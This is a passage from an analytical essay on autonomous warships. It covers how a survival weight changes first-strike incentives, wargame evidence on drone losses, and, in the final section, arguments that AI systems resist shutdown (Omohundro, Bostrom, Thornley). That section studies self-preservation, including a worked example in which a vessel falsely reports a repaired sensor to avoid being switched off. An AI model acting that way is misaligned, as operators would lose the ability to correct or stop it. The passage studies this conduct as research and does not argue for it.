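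These vessels deter without fearing anything, and their fixed distance is easy to announce. A survival weight would make their behaviour harder to predict, because each vessel's choice would depend on its estimate of danger. It might let a ship pass on a clear afternoon and fire on the same ship in fog. Sacks recommends large demonstrations to show an enemy what new weapons can do, but an exercise without real danger would reveal little about how much a vessel values its survival. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Two governments could use it to describe how their vessels make decisions, though neither could easily check the other's description.

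The machine also has to understand its enemy. Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists three conditions for deterrence: both sides are rational, the adversary believes in the defender's strength and resolve, and the adversary receives and understands the threat. Johnson doubts that machines would meet them. A system built to seek tactical advantage might mistake a rival's show of resolve for the start of an attack, even if the rival was trying to avoid a fight. RAND researchers likewise concluded from a wargame that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Johnson concludes that classical deterrence theory no longer applies, and that a confrontation between machines would make it effectively redundant.

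That goes too far, because Ellsberg's formula requires only that a decision-maker compare expected values, and a machine built to do this may fit the formula better than a tired president does. Johnson's objections apply mainly to the machine's estimate of the probability of attack, p. A vessel with a sensible critical risk may still fire on a harmless rival because it has badly overestimated p, a mistake that deterrence theory can describe but would not prevent.

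Reassurance is difficult for a different reason. Lonergan points out that a state may be unable to promise restraint if it has delegated the decision to a machine and cannot easily reverse that delegation. A vessel that expects its rival to sink it whether or not it fires has nothing to gain by holding fire, however large its *s*.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a related case, the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do all the intellectual work people do. In this model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would strike every competitor. The loss from a catastrophe reduces the payoffs of waiting and moving equally, so it doesn't affect the decision about when to move, and competitors race no matter how large the loss is. A large enough penalty on only the competitor who moves does slow the race. Similarly,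 the fear of mutual annihilation restrains a vessel only if it believes that waiting would avoid annihilation.

### One copy among thousands

The designer must also choose what the survival weight *s* applies to. If it applies to software that the navy also runs on a thousand other hulls, threatening one hull achieves little, for the reasons Arbel and colleagues gave. The designer could apply *s* to the one hull instead, but the machine would then prioritize its own hull over the rest of the fleet, which few navies would want.

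Valuing survival makes a machine deterrable only if its enemy can threaten what it values. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes an extreme case in which an AI system outside human control might be strongly self-preserving. If it could also copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, legal liability and even military force might have little effect on it, although it would have plenty to lose.

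### Adding a survival weight to Ellsberg's formula

The objections so far suggest that fear may fail to restrain a machine. Fear may also make the machine more likely to shoot first. The illustration below extends Ellsberg's formula and uses invented numbers. Neither Ellsberg nor Matei proposed this extension.

Ellsberg's four results were W if both sides wait, F if one side strikes first, S if it waits while the other strikes, and B if both strike. Let each now stand for what the result is worth to the vessel's mission, and add *s* times the vessel's chance of survival. That chance is

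- 1 if both vessels wait
- a if it strikes first while its rival waits
- b if it waits while its rival strikes
- c if both strike.

The four values become W + *s*, F + *s*a, S + *s*b and B + *s*c, and the critical risk is

p* = [(W − F) + *s*(1 − a)] / {[(W − F) + *s*(1 − a)] + [(B − S) + *s*(c − b)]}.

The survival weight *s* appears in two terms. The first, *s*(1 − a), is the survival that the vessel risks by starting a fight with a rival that would have stayed peaceful. It raises the critical risk, which is the restraint Matei had in mind. The second, *s*(c − b), is the survival that the vessel gains by shooting when its rival is about to shoot anyway. Matei leaves out this second term, which lowers the critical risk.

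In the first row of the earlier table, W − F = 40 and B − S = 20, so the critical risk is 40/60, or 0.67, when *s* = 0. If *s* is 100 instead, the vessel values its survival as much as the difference between peace and being caught by surprise.

Suppose first that the vessels are vulnerable, so whoever shoots first usually wins. A vessel that strikes first has a 90 per cent chance of survival (a = 0.9), one that waits and is hit has a 10 per cent chance (b = 0.1), and if both shoot, each has an even chance (c = 0.5). The critical risk is (40 + 10) / (40 + 10 + 20 + 40) = 50/110, or 0.45. A vessel without fear would wait until it thought an attack was about twice as likely as not, but one that fears destruction shoots once it puts the risk above 0.45, even if it thinks its rival will probably stay peaceful.

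Now suppose both vessels are hard to disable quickly, so either can return fire after a first strike. Attacking first is then no safer than an exchange of fire (a = 0.5, c = 0.5), and waiting is only slightly worse (b = 0.45). The critical risk is (40 + 50) / (40 + 50 + 20 + 5) = 90/115, or 0.78, so in this case fear makes the vessel more willing to wait.

| Situation | a | b | c | *s* = 0 | *s* = 50 | *s* = 100 | *s* without limit |
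|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shot always wins | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Vulnerable vessels | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Survivable vessels | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Any fight sinks both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1 |

As long as shooting back improves the vessel's chances (c greater than b), a survival weight raises the critical risk only if

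(1 − a) / (c − b) > (W − F) / (B − S).

The right-hand side is the ratio of what the mission loses when the vessel breaks the peace to what it gains when the vessel avoids being caught waiting. With these numbers it is 2. The left-hand side is the same ratio for the vessel's survival, which is 0.25 for the vulnerable vessels and 10 for the survivable ones. As *s* grows, the vessel's choice depends less on the mission ratio and more on the survival ratio. Fear therefore helps if starting a fight greatly endangers the vessel and shooting back protects it only a little, but does harm if the first shot is the best protection available.

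Fear thus tends to amplify the effect of the weapons. A survival weight makes two vessels even steadier if they already have the kind of protection that Wohlstetter and Schelling recommended, but quicker to strike first if they lack it. A designer would most want extra restraint in the second case.

Matei's scenario could belong in either the top or the bottom row of the table. He expects evenly matched machines to destroy each other, and if any fight would sink both vessels, machines that fear destruction have a very good reason not to start one. But machines that almost never miss might sink an opponent before it could fire back, so whichever fired first would always win.

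A good backup on shore removes most of the caution that fear of destruction would add, along with most of the danger. If the owner can restore a sunk vessel's software with probability r, and the vessel counts this as survival, then 1 − a and c − b are both multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.9, a weight of 100 works like a weight of 10, and the vulnerable vessel's critical risk is 0.63 instead of 0.45.

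### When both vessels are afraid

The formula takes p as given, but p depends on what the rival is likely to do, and the rival may be just as afraid. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two armed groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. If both groups know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last whenever it is worth more than a successful surprise attack. In that case only W and F matter, and extra fear of destruction can only help keep the peace.

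The result changes if each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. Suppose each attacks when its estimate falls below some cut-off. A group whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off knows that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it faces roughly an even chance of attack. Peace between two similar groups is then stable only if waiting is still better at p = 0.5, that is, if the critical risk is above one half. This remains true however small the errors become.

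Two vulnerable vessels with no survival weight pass this test because their critical risk is 0.67. They fail it once *s* exceeds about 67, and at *s* = 100 their critical risk is only 0.45. In this model, vessels that fail the test would attack each other at once, even though both prefer peace and have almost perfect information.

For groups that differ, Chassang and Padro i Miquel compare the product of the two sides' losses from breaking the peace with the product of their gains from shooting in a fight that is coming anyway. Peace holds if the product of the losses is larger. If only one vulnerable vessel has *s* = 100, the losses multiply to 50 × 40 = 2,000 and the gains to 60 × 20 = 1,200, so peace holds. If both have it, the losses multiply to 50 × 50 = 2,500 and the gains to 60 × 60 = 3,600, so peace fails. With these numbers, peace would therefore fail if every combatant adopted the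 fear of annihilation, as Matei wants.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel found the same pattern with weapons. More destructive weapons make war worse for both sides, which weakens the temptation to attack a peaceful rival. But they may also hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, which strengthens the reason to shoot first. In their model, nuclear weapons typically help keep the peace because both sides face ruin no matter who attacks first, while less destructive weapons such as semi-automatic guns may undermine it. A survival weight resembles an increase in destructiveness because it makes the loss of a vessel count for more.

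### What the Golden Rule adds

Matei wanted machines both to fear destruction and to follow the Golden Rule, treating other machines and people as they themselves would want to be treated. The rule depends on the fear, because a machine that did not mind being sunk could sink others without breaking the rule.

The Golden Rule changes the critical risk more than fear does. Suppose that a vulnerable vessel with *s* = 100 values its rival's survival as much as its own. If it attacks a peaceful rival, the rival's chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.1, which adds 90 to the loss from breaking the peace. If it returns fire, the rival's chance falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which subtracts 40 from the benefit of shooting back. The critical risk becomes 140/160, or 0.88, compared with 0.45 for fear alone. Even if the vessel valued its rival's survival only about two-fifths as much as its own, its critical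 risk would return to 0.67, its level before the designer added any fear.

A navy seems unlikely to buy a warship that values an enemy ship's survival as highly as its own. But this result shows that Matei's proposal is better as a whole than its most striking part, the fear of destruction, is alone, and that a designer who kept the fear but dropped the Golden Rule could end up with something more dangerous than the original machine.

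Matei would also spread each decision over several independent routines, which is called N-version decision-making. Each routine has slightly different information and its own "commandment of self-preservation". A majority vote can remove most random errors. If each of five routines wrongly decides to fire 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority does so less than 1 per cent of the time. But voting offers no protection against a motive that all five share. If fear makes shooting first look like the safest choice, every routine will tend to vote for it.

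Matei and Bertino (2018), in *Can N-version Decision-Making Prevent the Rebirth of HAL 9000 in Military Camo?*, thought the main danger was machines that wanted to be individuals, because such a machine might complete its mission even if doing so killed its operators. They proposed protecting operators with the Golden Rule and a group of routines that check one another. But telling each routine to preserve itself seems likely to encourage the individuality that worried them.

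### What the model leaves out

The vessels in the formula can only wait or strike, but a real vessel could also retreat. Omitting this option is unfair to Matei, who hopes fear will lead vessels to retreat. Suppose that retreat is worth 30 to the mission and gives the vessel a 95 per cent chance of survival. A vulnerable vessel with *s* = 0 waits until it estimates the risk of attack at 67 per cent, shoots if the risk is between 67 and 75 per cent, and retreats if it is higher. With *s* = 100, it never shoots first, but waits until the risk reaches about 39 per cent and then retreats.

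An escape route can therefore make fear useful rather than dangerous, but only if escape is likely enough. With the same numbers, the frightened vessel needs about an 84 per cent chance of getting away before it will never shoot first. If the chance is only 60 per cent, it shoots first whenever it estimates the risk of attack at between 45 and 75 per cent. Two vessels may both have room to escape in open water but not at close range in a narrow strait.

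The model also leaves out warning shots, jamming and radio calls, any of which might settle the encounter without a sinking. It includes only two vessels, so it can't show others nearby joining in. It assumes that each vessel estimates its chances of survival correctly, although an error in a or b could reverse the effect of *s*. It accounts for the wider war that a sinking might start only if the designer has included that risk in the four mission values.

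Even a designer who knew all these numbers would have trouble choosing a single *s*, because the chances of survival depend on the encounter as well as the vessel. At long range in daylight, a vessel may have time to see a missile coming and fire back, so fear may make it more willing to wait. A few hours later, the same vessel with the same software may meet its rival at close range in fog, where fear gives it a reason to fire first.

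## The opposite argument: machines that can afford to be lost

If a drive to survive can make a vessel fire first in fog, its designer might do better to leave that drive out. Arkin takes this view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He thinks armed robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and his first reason is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at. It need not have self-preservation as its main drive, "if at all". Its commander can sacrifice it, so it doesn't need to fire before it has identified a target.

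### Holding fire when the target is uncertain

A short calculation, which is not Arkin's own, shows what this is worth. Suppose that a boat approaches a patrol vessel in fog, and the vessel puts the probability that the boat is about to attack at q. Firing on a harmless boat costs C. Holding fire against a hostile one costs V, the value of the vessel and anyone aboard. Holding fire has the lower expected cost as long as

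q < C / (C + V).

Let C be 100. With a crew aboard, V might be 300, and the vessel should fire once it estimates the chance of an attack at more than 25 per cent. Without a crew, V might be only 25, and the vessel can wait until that estimate passes 80 per cent. A survival weight of 275 would bring the limit back to 25 per cent, which would undo the benefit of leaving the crew ashore.

Arkin's robot could even let the other boat shoot first. Its owner might lose the robot but would then know that the boat was hostile, and another vessel could respond. This is a small-scale version of what Wohlstetter wanted from nuclear forces, and both require that some forces survive to strike back.

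Waiting risks little only if the vessel protects nothing but itself. If it is escorting a ferry, waiting to be hit endangers the passengers too. Some uncrewed vessels are also expensive. A large one with a V of 150 should fire at 40 per cent, much sooner than a small one.

Arkin's evidence is about people. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians, and violations were more common among those who had lost a member of their team. Arkin also cites the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly because people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. These are good reasons to want calmer decisions, but they don't show that a machine would make them, and Arkin describes his own laboratory's work on such machines as very preliminary.

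His article also includes evidence for the other side. In US Army interviews with 400 men during the Second World War, only 15 per cent said they had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure, but if it is even roughly right, human soldiers often hold fire already, and a machine that fired whenever its calculations supported firing might shoot more often than they do.

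### Speed without fear

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, mention the claim that machines with no instinct for self-preservation could delay returning fire. They then describe a crisis in which delay might be disastrous because two rivals have swarms of armed drones close to each other. At any sign of an attack, the control software has a split second to evade or fire back before it loses the swarm. It might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, or a malfunction for the start of an assault. If it fires in error, the other swarm then has a real attack to respond to.

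Although each drone is expendable, the swarm as a whole may not be. An owner who could lose all of it to one volley has a reason to program it to shoot quickly, even if every drone has a survival weight of zero. In Ellsberg's terms, being caught waiting (S) is much worse for that owner than fighting back at once (B).

Altmann and Sauer give examples of civilian programs that ran out of control in a similar way. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. As an example with invented percentages, suppose one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 per cent more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a $100 book passes $23 million after 58 rounds. Schelling's warning systems were stable only if the two sides' responses multiplied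 to less than 1. These programs' responses multiply to more than 1, so the price keeps rising even though neither program faces a threat.

One of the booksellers eventually stepped in before anyone had bought the book. When high-speed trading helped cause a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2010, the authorities' "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Two navies have no authority above them that can do the same. During the Cold War, people had between ten minutes and several hours to check a false alarm, and Altmann and Sauer think that fast autonomous weapons would remove that time. Rivals also cannot rehearse such an encounter, since neither will share its software with the other.

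This argument does not refute Arkin's. A machine whose loss matters little can wait, but its owner may not let it. If the faster swarm usually wins, each navy will be tempted to give up the patience that Arkin values. Altmann and Sauer accept that the danger depends on both sides having such weapons, and their examples of runaway programs come from shops and stock markets, where waiting risks losing money rather than a fleet.

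Wargames provide a little evidence. In a game that RAND reported in 2020, players fought a conventional conflict using AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. One game can show that this might happen, but not how often.

The crisis simulations in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* at first seem to contradict RAND. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, ran two exercises in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They acted for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear rival. CSIS had scripted Purple State's moves so that the crisis worsened over three rounds, from threats to limited missile strikes and then to large conventional attacks. It randomly assigned the players to two groups. One had an intelligence estimate of how far the rival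 used AI, and the other knew that it used AI but not how much or where.

The two groups chose responses of about the same severity in the opening round, and their later estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly. CSIS concluded that this runs against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival that used AI, so the exercises could not show how players would have treated a rival without it. CSIS suggests adding a group that faces a rival without AI. With only 29 players, the exercises could easily have missed a moderate difference. The players also chose from a menu at human speed, so the exercises could not test what happens when two machines react to each other in a split second.

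CSIS did find one significant difference. After the large attacks of the last round, players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional response, hoping that a hard blow would make up for their lack of knowledge and end the fighting. This matters for Arkin's vessel because its patience can calm a rival only if the rival knows about it.

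### When a government loses a machine

Arkin's claim is about how a machine behaves in a fight. Supporters of drones often make a separate claim, that a government will be less angry and less likely to retaliate if it loses only a machine than if it loses people. Either claim could be true without the other. A navy might not retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed vessel that had fired on a fishing boat by mistake, but it might go to war over the loss of a billion-dollar one that had held its fire.

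The evidence about owners is much better. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The two countries were already close to a confrontation because President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement. The World (2022) argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump made a similar point, saying that nobody had been aboard and that it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

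The lack of a crew probably did matter, but the United States still came within minutes of bombing Iran over a drone. Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped air strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compares two incidents between Turkey and Russia. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the incidents differed in more than the presence of a crew, so they can't show how Russia would have responded if the jet had been a drone.

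A wargame can do something close to that. In the autumn of 2017, Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same event. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over neighbouring Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

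None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three MC-12 teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. One officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players joked about the missing crew. The MC-12 teams were angrier, and two of the three decided to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

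Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not treat the result as statistical proof, but chance does not explain it very well. If three of the seven teams would have struck whatever the aircraft, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group. Another limitation is that the players were planners rather than presidents, who have to think about voters.

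Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. They chose from five responses, from doing nothing to a limited air strike on the missile site. The survey also varied what had happened to the pilot of the crewed aircraft. On average, officers wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. They seem to have reacted to the attack on a crewed aircraft as well as to any death.

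Three of the four drone teams still worried that a weak response would invite further attacks, perhaps on aircraft with people in them, and one threatened to use force next time. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, especially if it has only a few. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review of naval operations by an American research organisation, adds that a state may act to recover or destroy a captured system if its technology is sensitive enough.

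All of this evidence is about harm done to machines. If an autonomous vessel in the strait sank a crewed ship, its owner's calm about losing hardware would do little to reduce anger in the country that lost the crew.

### Easier to send, and easier to shoot at

A government that risks no crew may use force in disputes it would otherwise have left alone. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for force by making it seem low-risk to their users. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, think that as autonomous weapons become more capable, governments will need to risk fewer soldiers, so wars may become more frequent even if each one kills fewer civilians. They also expect weaker countries that cannot inflict casualties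 on an army of machines to turn to terrorism or assassination instead. They recommend keeping a significant number of people on the battlefield, which is nearly the opposite of Arkin's advice.

The other side may also be quicker to shoot. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they thought its owner was unlikely to retaliate. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) describes a similar pattern in Europe. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but when three Russian fighter jets crossed into Estonia in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

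Whether drones make war more or less likely overall therefore depends on both how many incidents they cause and how each one ends. Suppose crewed patrols lead to one shootdown a year, with a 10 per cent chance of a wider conflict. If drones cut that chance to 3 per cent per shootdown but raise the number of shootdowns to five, the yearly chance of a wider conflict is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent. With three shootdowns it is about 9 per cent. These figures are invented, and the wargames do not supply real ones, because every team started after Katunia had shot down an aircraft.

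Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, treats the same ease of use as an advantage because a state can press or resist a claim with less danger than if people were aboard. China, for example, regularly flies drones near islands in the East China Sea that both it and Japan claim. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, adds that drones can gather intelligence that helps to avert a larger conflict, and that an attack by a drone offends the victim's honour less. But Lin-Greenberg also warns of a "moral hazard", in which leaders who see little to lose in using drones get into more confrontations.

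CNA's review deals with the conditions most like those in the strait. It covers uncrewed systems that navies expected to use in peacetime competition at sea between 2017 and 2025, and it found some support for both views. When no lives are at stake, commanders may be more patient about protecting a vessel, but they may also worry less about the consequences of sending one out or interfering with someone else's. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation. The United States replied that the drone had the legal immunity of a state vessel and that the seizure was unlawful. With a crewed submarine, both governments would have had a much clearer idea of what was off limits.

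RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) examines whether robots make leaders more willing to fight. It is a doctoral dissertation, submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026. It models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would be marginal.

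The dissertation also includes a study of Russian public opinion, in which robotic weapons had no significant effect on support for a military intervention and moral arguments mattered most. This counts against the idea that the public restrains its leaders until robots replace soldiers, but does not rule it out. The study covered one scenario in one country, and in earlier surveys that Lin-Greenberg cites, Americans were more willing to support the use of drones than of crewed aircraft.

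### Machines as tripwires

Governments sometimes station soldiers where they could not win, as what strategists call a tripwire force. In 1961 the United States sent an army brigade to West Berlin, which was surrounded by Soviet forces. The brigade could not have held the city, but invading Soviet troops would have had to fight it, and the United States could hardly have ignored the deaths of its soldiers. Sacks borrows the political scientist Glenn Snyder's comparison of such a force to a plate-glass window that an aggressor has to smash on the way in.

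The restraint that the drone teams showed after the shootdown would make drones a poor tripwire. Suppose that a rival would gain 10 by seizing an island and lose 50 if the defender went to war over it. The rival can expect to gain from seizing the island if the chance of war is below 20 per cent. A garrison would therefore deter the rival if killing it made war 60 per cent likely, but a line of drones would not if destroying it made war only 10 per cent likely. A government cannot easily have both restraint and deterrence, because a rival who knows that it will overlook the loss of its machines also knows that attacking them is fairly safe. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, asks whether the logic of war will still require human sacrifice even when machines could take people's place, and tripwires are one reason to think that it might.

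Sacks's blockade is a different kind of tripwire because its autonomous vessels themselves fire on any foreign craft that comes too close. They can respond only to ships within their range, and they do not commit their government to a war, as the deaths of a garrison might. If a rival destroyed the vessels from a distance, the defender's leaders would have to decide, like the drone teams, what response the loss of some equipment justified.

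Sacks describes two other ways to show resolve, both from the political scientist James Fearon. A government can sink costs, by paying in advance for something like an overseas deployment, or tie its hands, by staking its leaders' credibility on a response. A fleet of uncrewed vessels can serve as a sunk cost if it is expensive enough, but then it is no longer expendable. A leader could tie the government's hands by publicly promising to treat an attack on the vessels as an attack on sailors. That might work, but the rival would have to believe the promise, whereas nobody doubts that a government cares about its dead.

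RAND's wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Perhaps allies and enemies judge the change differently, though a single game is not enough to tell. Players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, which a garrison can't do. Switching a vessel to automatic fire is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. But the speed of autonomous systems also caused the unintended escalation in that game, so a navy that signals this way gives up some of the ability to hold fire that made expendable machines attractive.

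### What the studies varied

Lin-Greenberg varied whether the aircraft had a crew, while CSIS varied how much players knew about a rival's AI. In RAND's game, the players themselves changed the level of autonomy. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, and tested how well these vehicles performed in battles between small American and Russian units. CNA reviewed operations instead of running an experiment, and the RAND dissertation relied mainly on a model of what states gain and lose by fighting.

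None of these studies varied how much a machine valued its own survival. Lin-Greenberg's Predator made no choices, since a remote pilot flies that kind of drone, and Dizikes reports that Lin-Greenberg considers the effect of greater autonomy an open question. The wargames therefore give reasonable support to the claim that people retaliate less for the loss of a machine, but they barely test Arkin's claim that a machine without fear would hold its fire. Crisis games in which language models make the decisions at least let researchers study a machine's own choices.

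An experiment on survival weight would not be hard to design. To test how people treat a machine that protects itself, researchers could give every team the same encounter with the same uncrewed vessel, tell half of them that its makers had built it to protect itself and the other half that they had given its survival no weight, and compare how soon each team fired. They could also study the machine's own behavior by running two simulated vessels against each other many times with different values of *s*. They would need to vary how easy the vessels are to sink, because giving weight to survival may make a vulnerable vessel quicker to fire and a sturdy one slower.

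## Why a machine that values survival has a reason to resist shutdown

Building an armed vessel without a drive to survive, as Arkin recommends, might make it slower to fire on an unidentified vessel in fog, but it would not make it easy to switch off. Even if the vessel gives its own survival no weight, it has to be running to guard the strait.

### Staying on as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was one of the first to make this argument. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) considers how far a chess-playing robot might go to stay on. Roboticists often answer worries about safety by saying that someone can always unplug the machine. But if the robot believes that one roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person, because being unplugged would stop it from winning games and nothing in its goal counts against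 murder. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, although members of his lecture audiences had shouted angry objections.

Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and self-preservation is his first example. The reasoning applies to any agent whose goal extends into the future and that could still help achieve it then.

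Omohundro describes these drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them, and he accepts that a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, do not produce them. Bostrom adds that software which can copy itself would care more about keeping its goals than about any particular machine, since a future self with different goals would no longer work towards the present ones. A vessel might therefore let its operator switch it off if an identical vessel were about to relieve it, but resist if the operator planned to reprogram it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives this some support, finding that even if an agent's desires are random, rational choice is biased towards preserving those desires, and also towards options that leave less to chance.

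A machine that has a reason to resist shutdown will not necessarily resist it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a qualified version of instrumental convergence, but argues that it is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A patrol vessel has no such chance, so instrumental convergence is less likely to predict whether it would interfere with its shutdown switch, which is what its designer needs to know.

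### Thornley's theorem

Thornley made the informal argument precise. He considers a machine at a moment when it can influence its own shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. If someone presses the button, the machine shuts down at once, and otherwise it carries on. Its choice affects the probability of a press and nothing else. Thornley assumes six things about the machine:

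- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
- It does not mind interfering with the button for its own sake. If two courses of events differ only in whether it tried to interfere, it ranks them equally.
- If it ranks two prospects equally, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
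- Its preferences are consistent in order: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

None of these assumptions is about survival. The proof begins with the third and fourth. Because the machine does not mind interfering, it values carrying on equally whether or not it has interfered with the button, and the same is true of shutting down. The three options therefore differ only in how likely each is to end in shutdown. A machine that prefers to carry on wants the option with the lowest chance of a press, so it will reliably try to prevent one, while a machine that prefers to be off will reliably try to cause one. Only a machine with no preference between being on and being off escapes this result.

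Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful machine will usually have a preference between a short life and a long one. He imagines a machine that discovers facts and can make between zero and five discoveries in either a short life or a long one. For a life of a given length, it prefers more discoveries to fewer. Suppose it ranks a short life with three discoveries and a long life with two equally. It must then prefer a short life with four discoveries to that long life. Each long life can therefore tie with at most one short life, so at most six of the 36 possible pairs are ties, and the machine has a preference in at least 30. This result also assumes that the machine can compare any two prospects. Some designers hope to drop that assumption to build agents that are neutral about how long they run.

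Interfering with shutdown usually takes time and energy, but Thornley's third theorem shows why this is a weak deterrent. A useful machine has to be patient enough to give up, say, 50 discoveries now for 101 at the next step. But a machine that patient would also give up 50 discoveries to delay its shutdown by one step, if it could make 101 in the extra step. The more patient it is, the more it will give up to delay shutdown. Chin describes a similar tension for engineers. An agent that quits at the first setback is useless for a long project, but one that persists against every obstacle may treat a shutdown order as another obstacle.

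### What a survival weight adds

Suppose staying on is worth 10 to a vessel's mission and being off is worth 0. If the vessel leaves its shutdown button alone, its operator will press it with probability 0.3. If the vessel interferes, perhaps by reporting that a faulty sensor is working again, the probability falls to 0.05. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7 if the vessel leaves the button alone and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 if it interferes. The vessel therefore gains 2.5 by interfering, even though its survival weight is zero.

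With a survival weight of 5, staying on is worth 15. The two expected values become 10.5 and 14.25, so the gain from interfering rises to 3.75. A survival weight therefore strengthens the machine's incentive to interfere, but removing the weight does not eliminate that incentive.

In general, if V is how much more the mission gains from having the vessel on than off, the gain from interfering is

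(0.3 − 0.05) × (V + *s*).

V can be zero or negative. A patrol may be over, or the vessel may be in the way of a rescue.

| State of the mission | V | Gain at *s* = 0 | Gain at *s* = 5 | Gain at *s* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol under way | 10 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Patrol finished | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Vessel in the way | −4 | −1 | 0.25 | 2.75 |

A survival weight strengthens the vessel's existing motive to resist shutdown while the patrol is under way, and creates that motive in the other two rows. A vessel with *s* = 0 that detects it is in the way has no reason to stay on, but one with *s* = 5 would still interfere with the shutdown button. The operator has the best reasons to switch the vessel off in these two cases.

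A negative survival weight would remove the vessel's motive to interfere with its shutdown only while the weight exactly offset V. Setting *s* at −10 would work when V is 10, but V changes from hour to hour. If V rose to 12, the vessel would again try to prevent its shutdown, and if V fell to 8, it would try to cause its own shutdown.

### Machines with more than one goal

Thorstad doubts these arguments show that people would have trouble stopping a machine whose actions were leading to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. His objection is limited to such cases, rather than shutdown in general.

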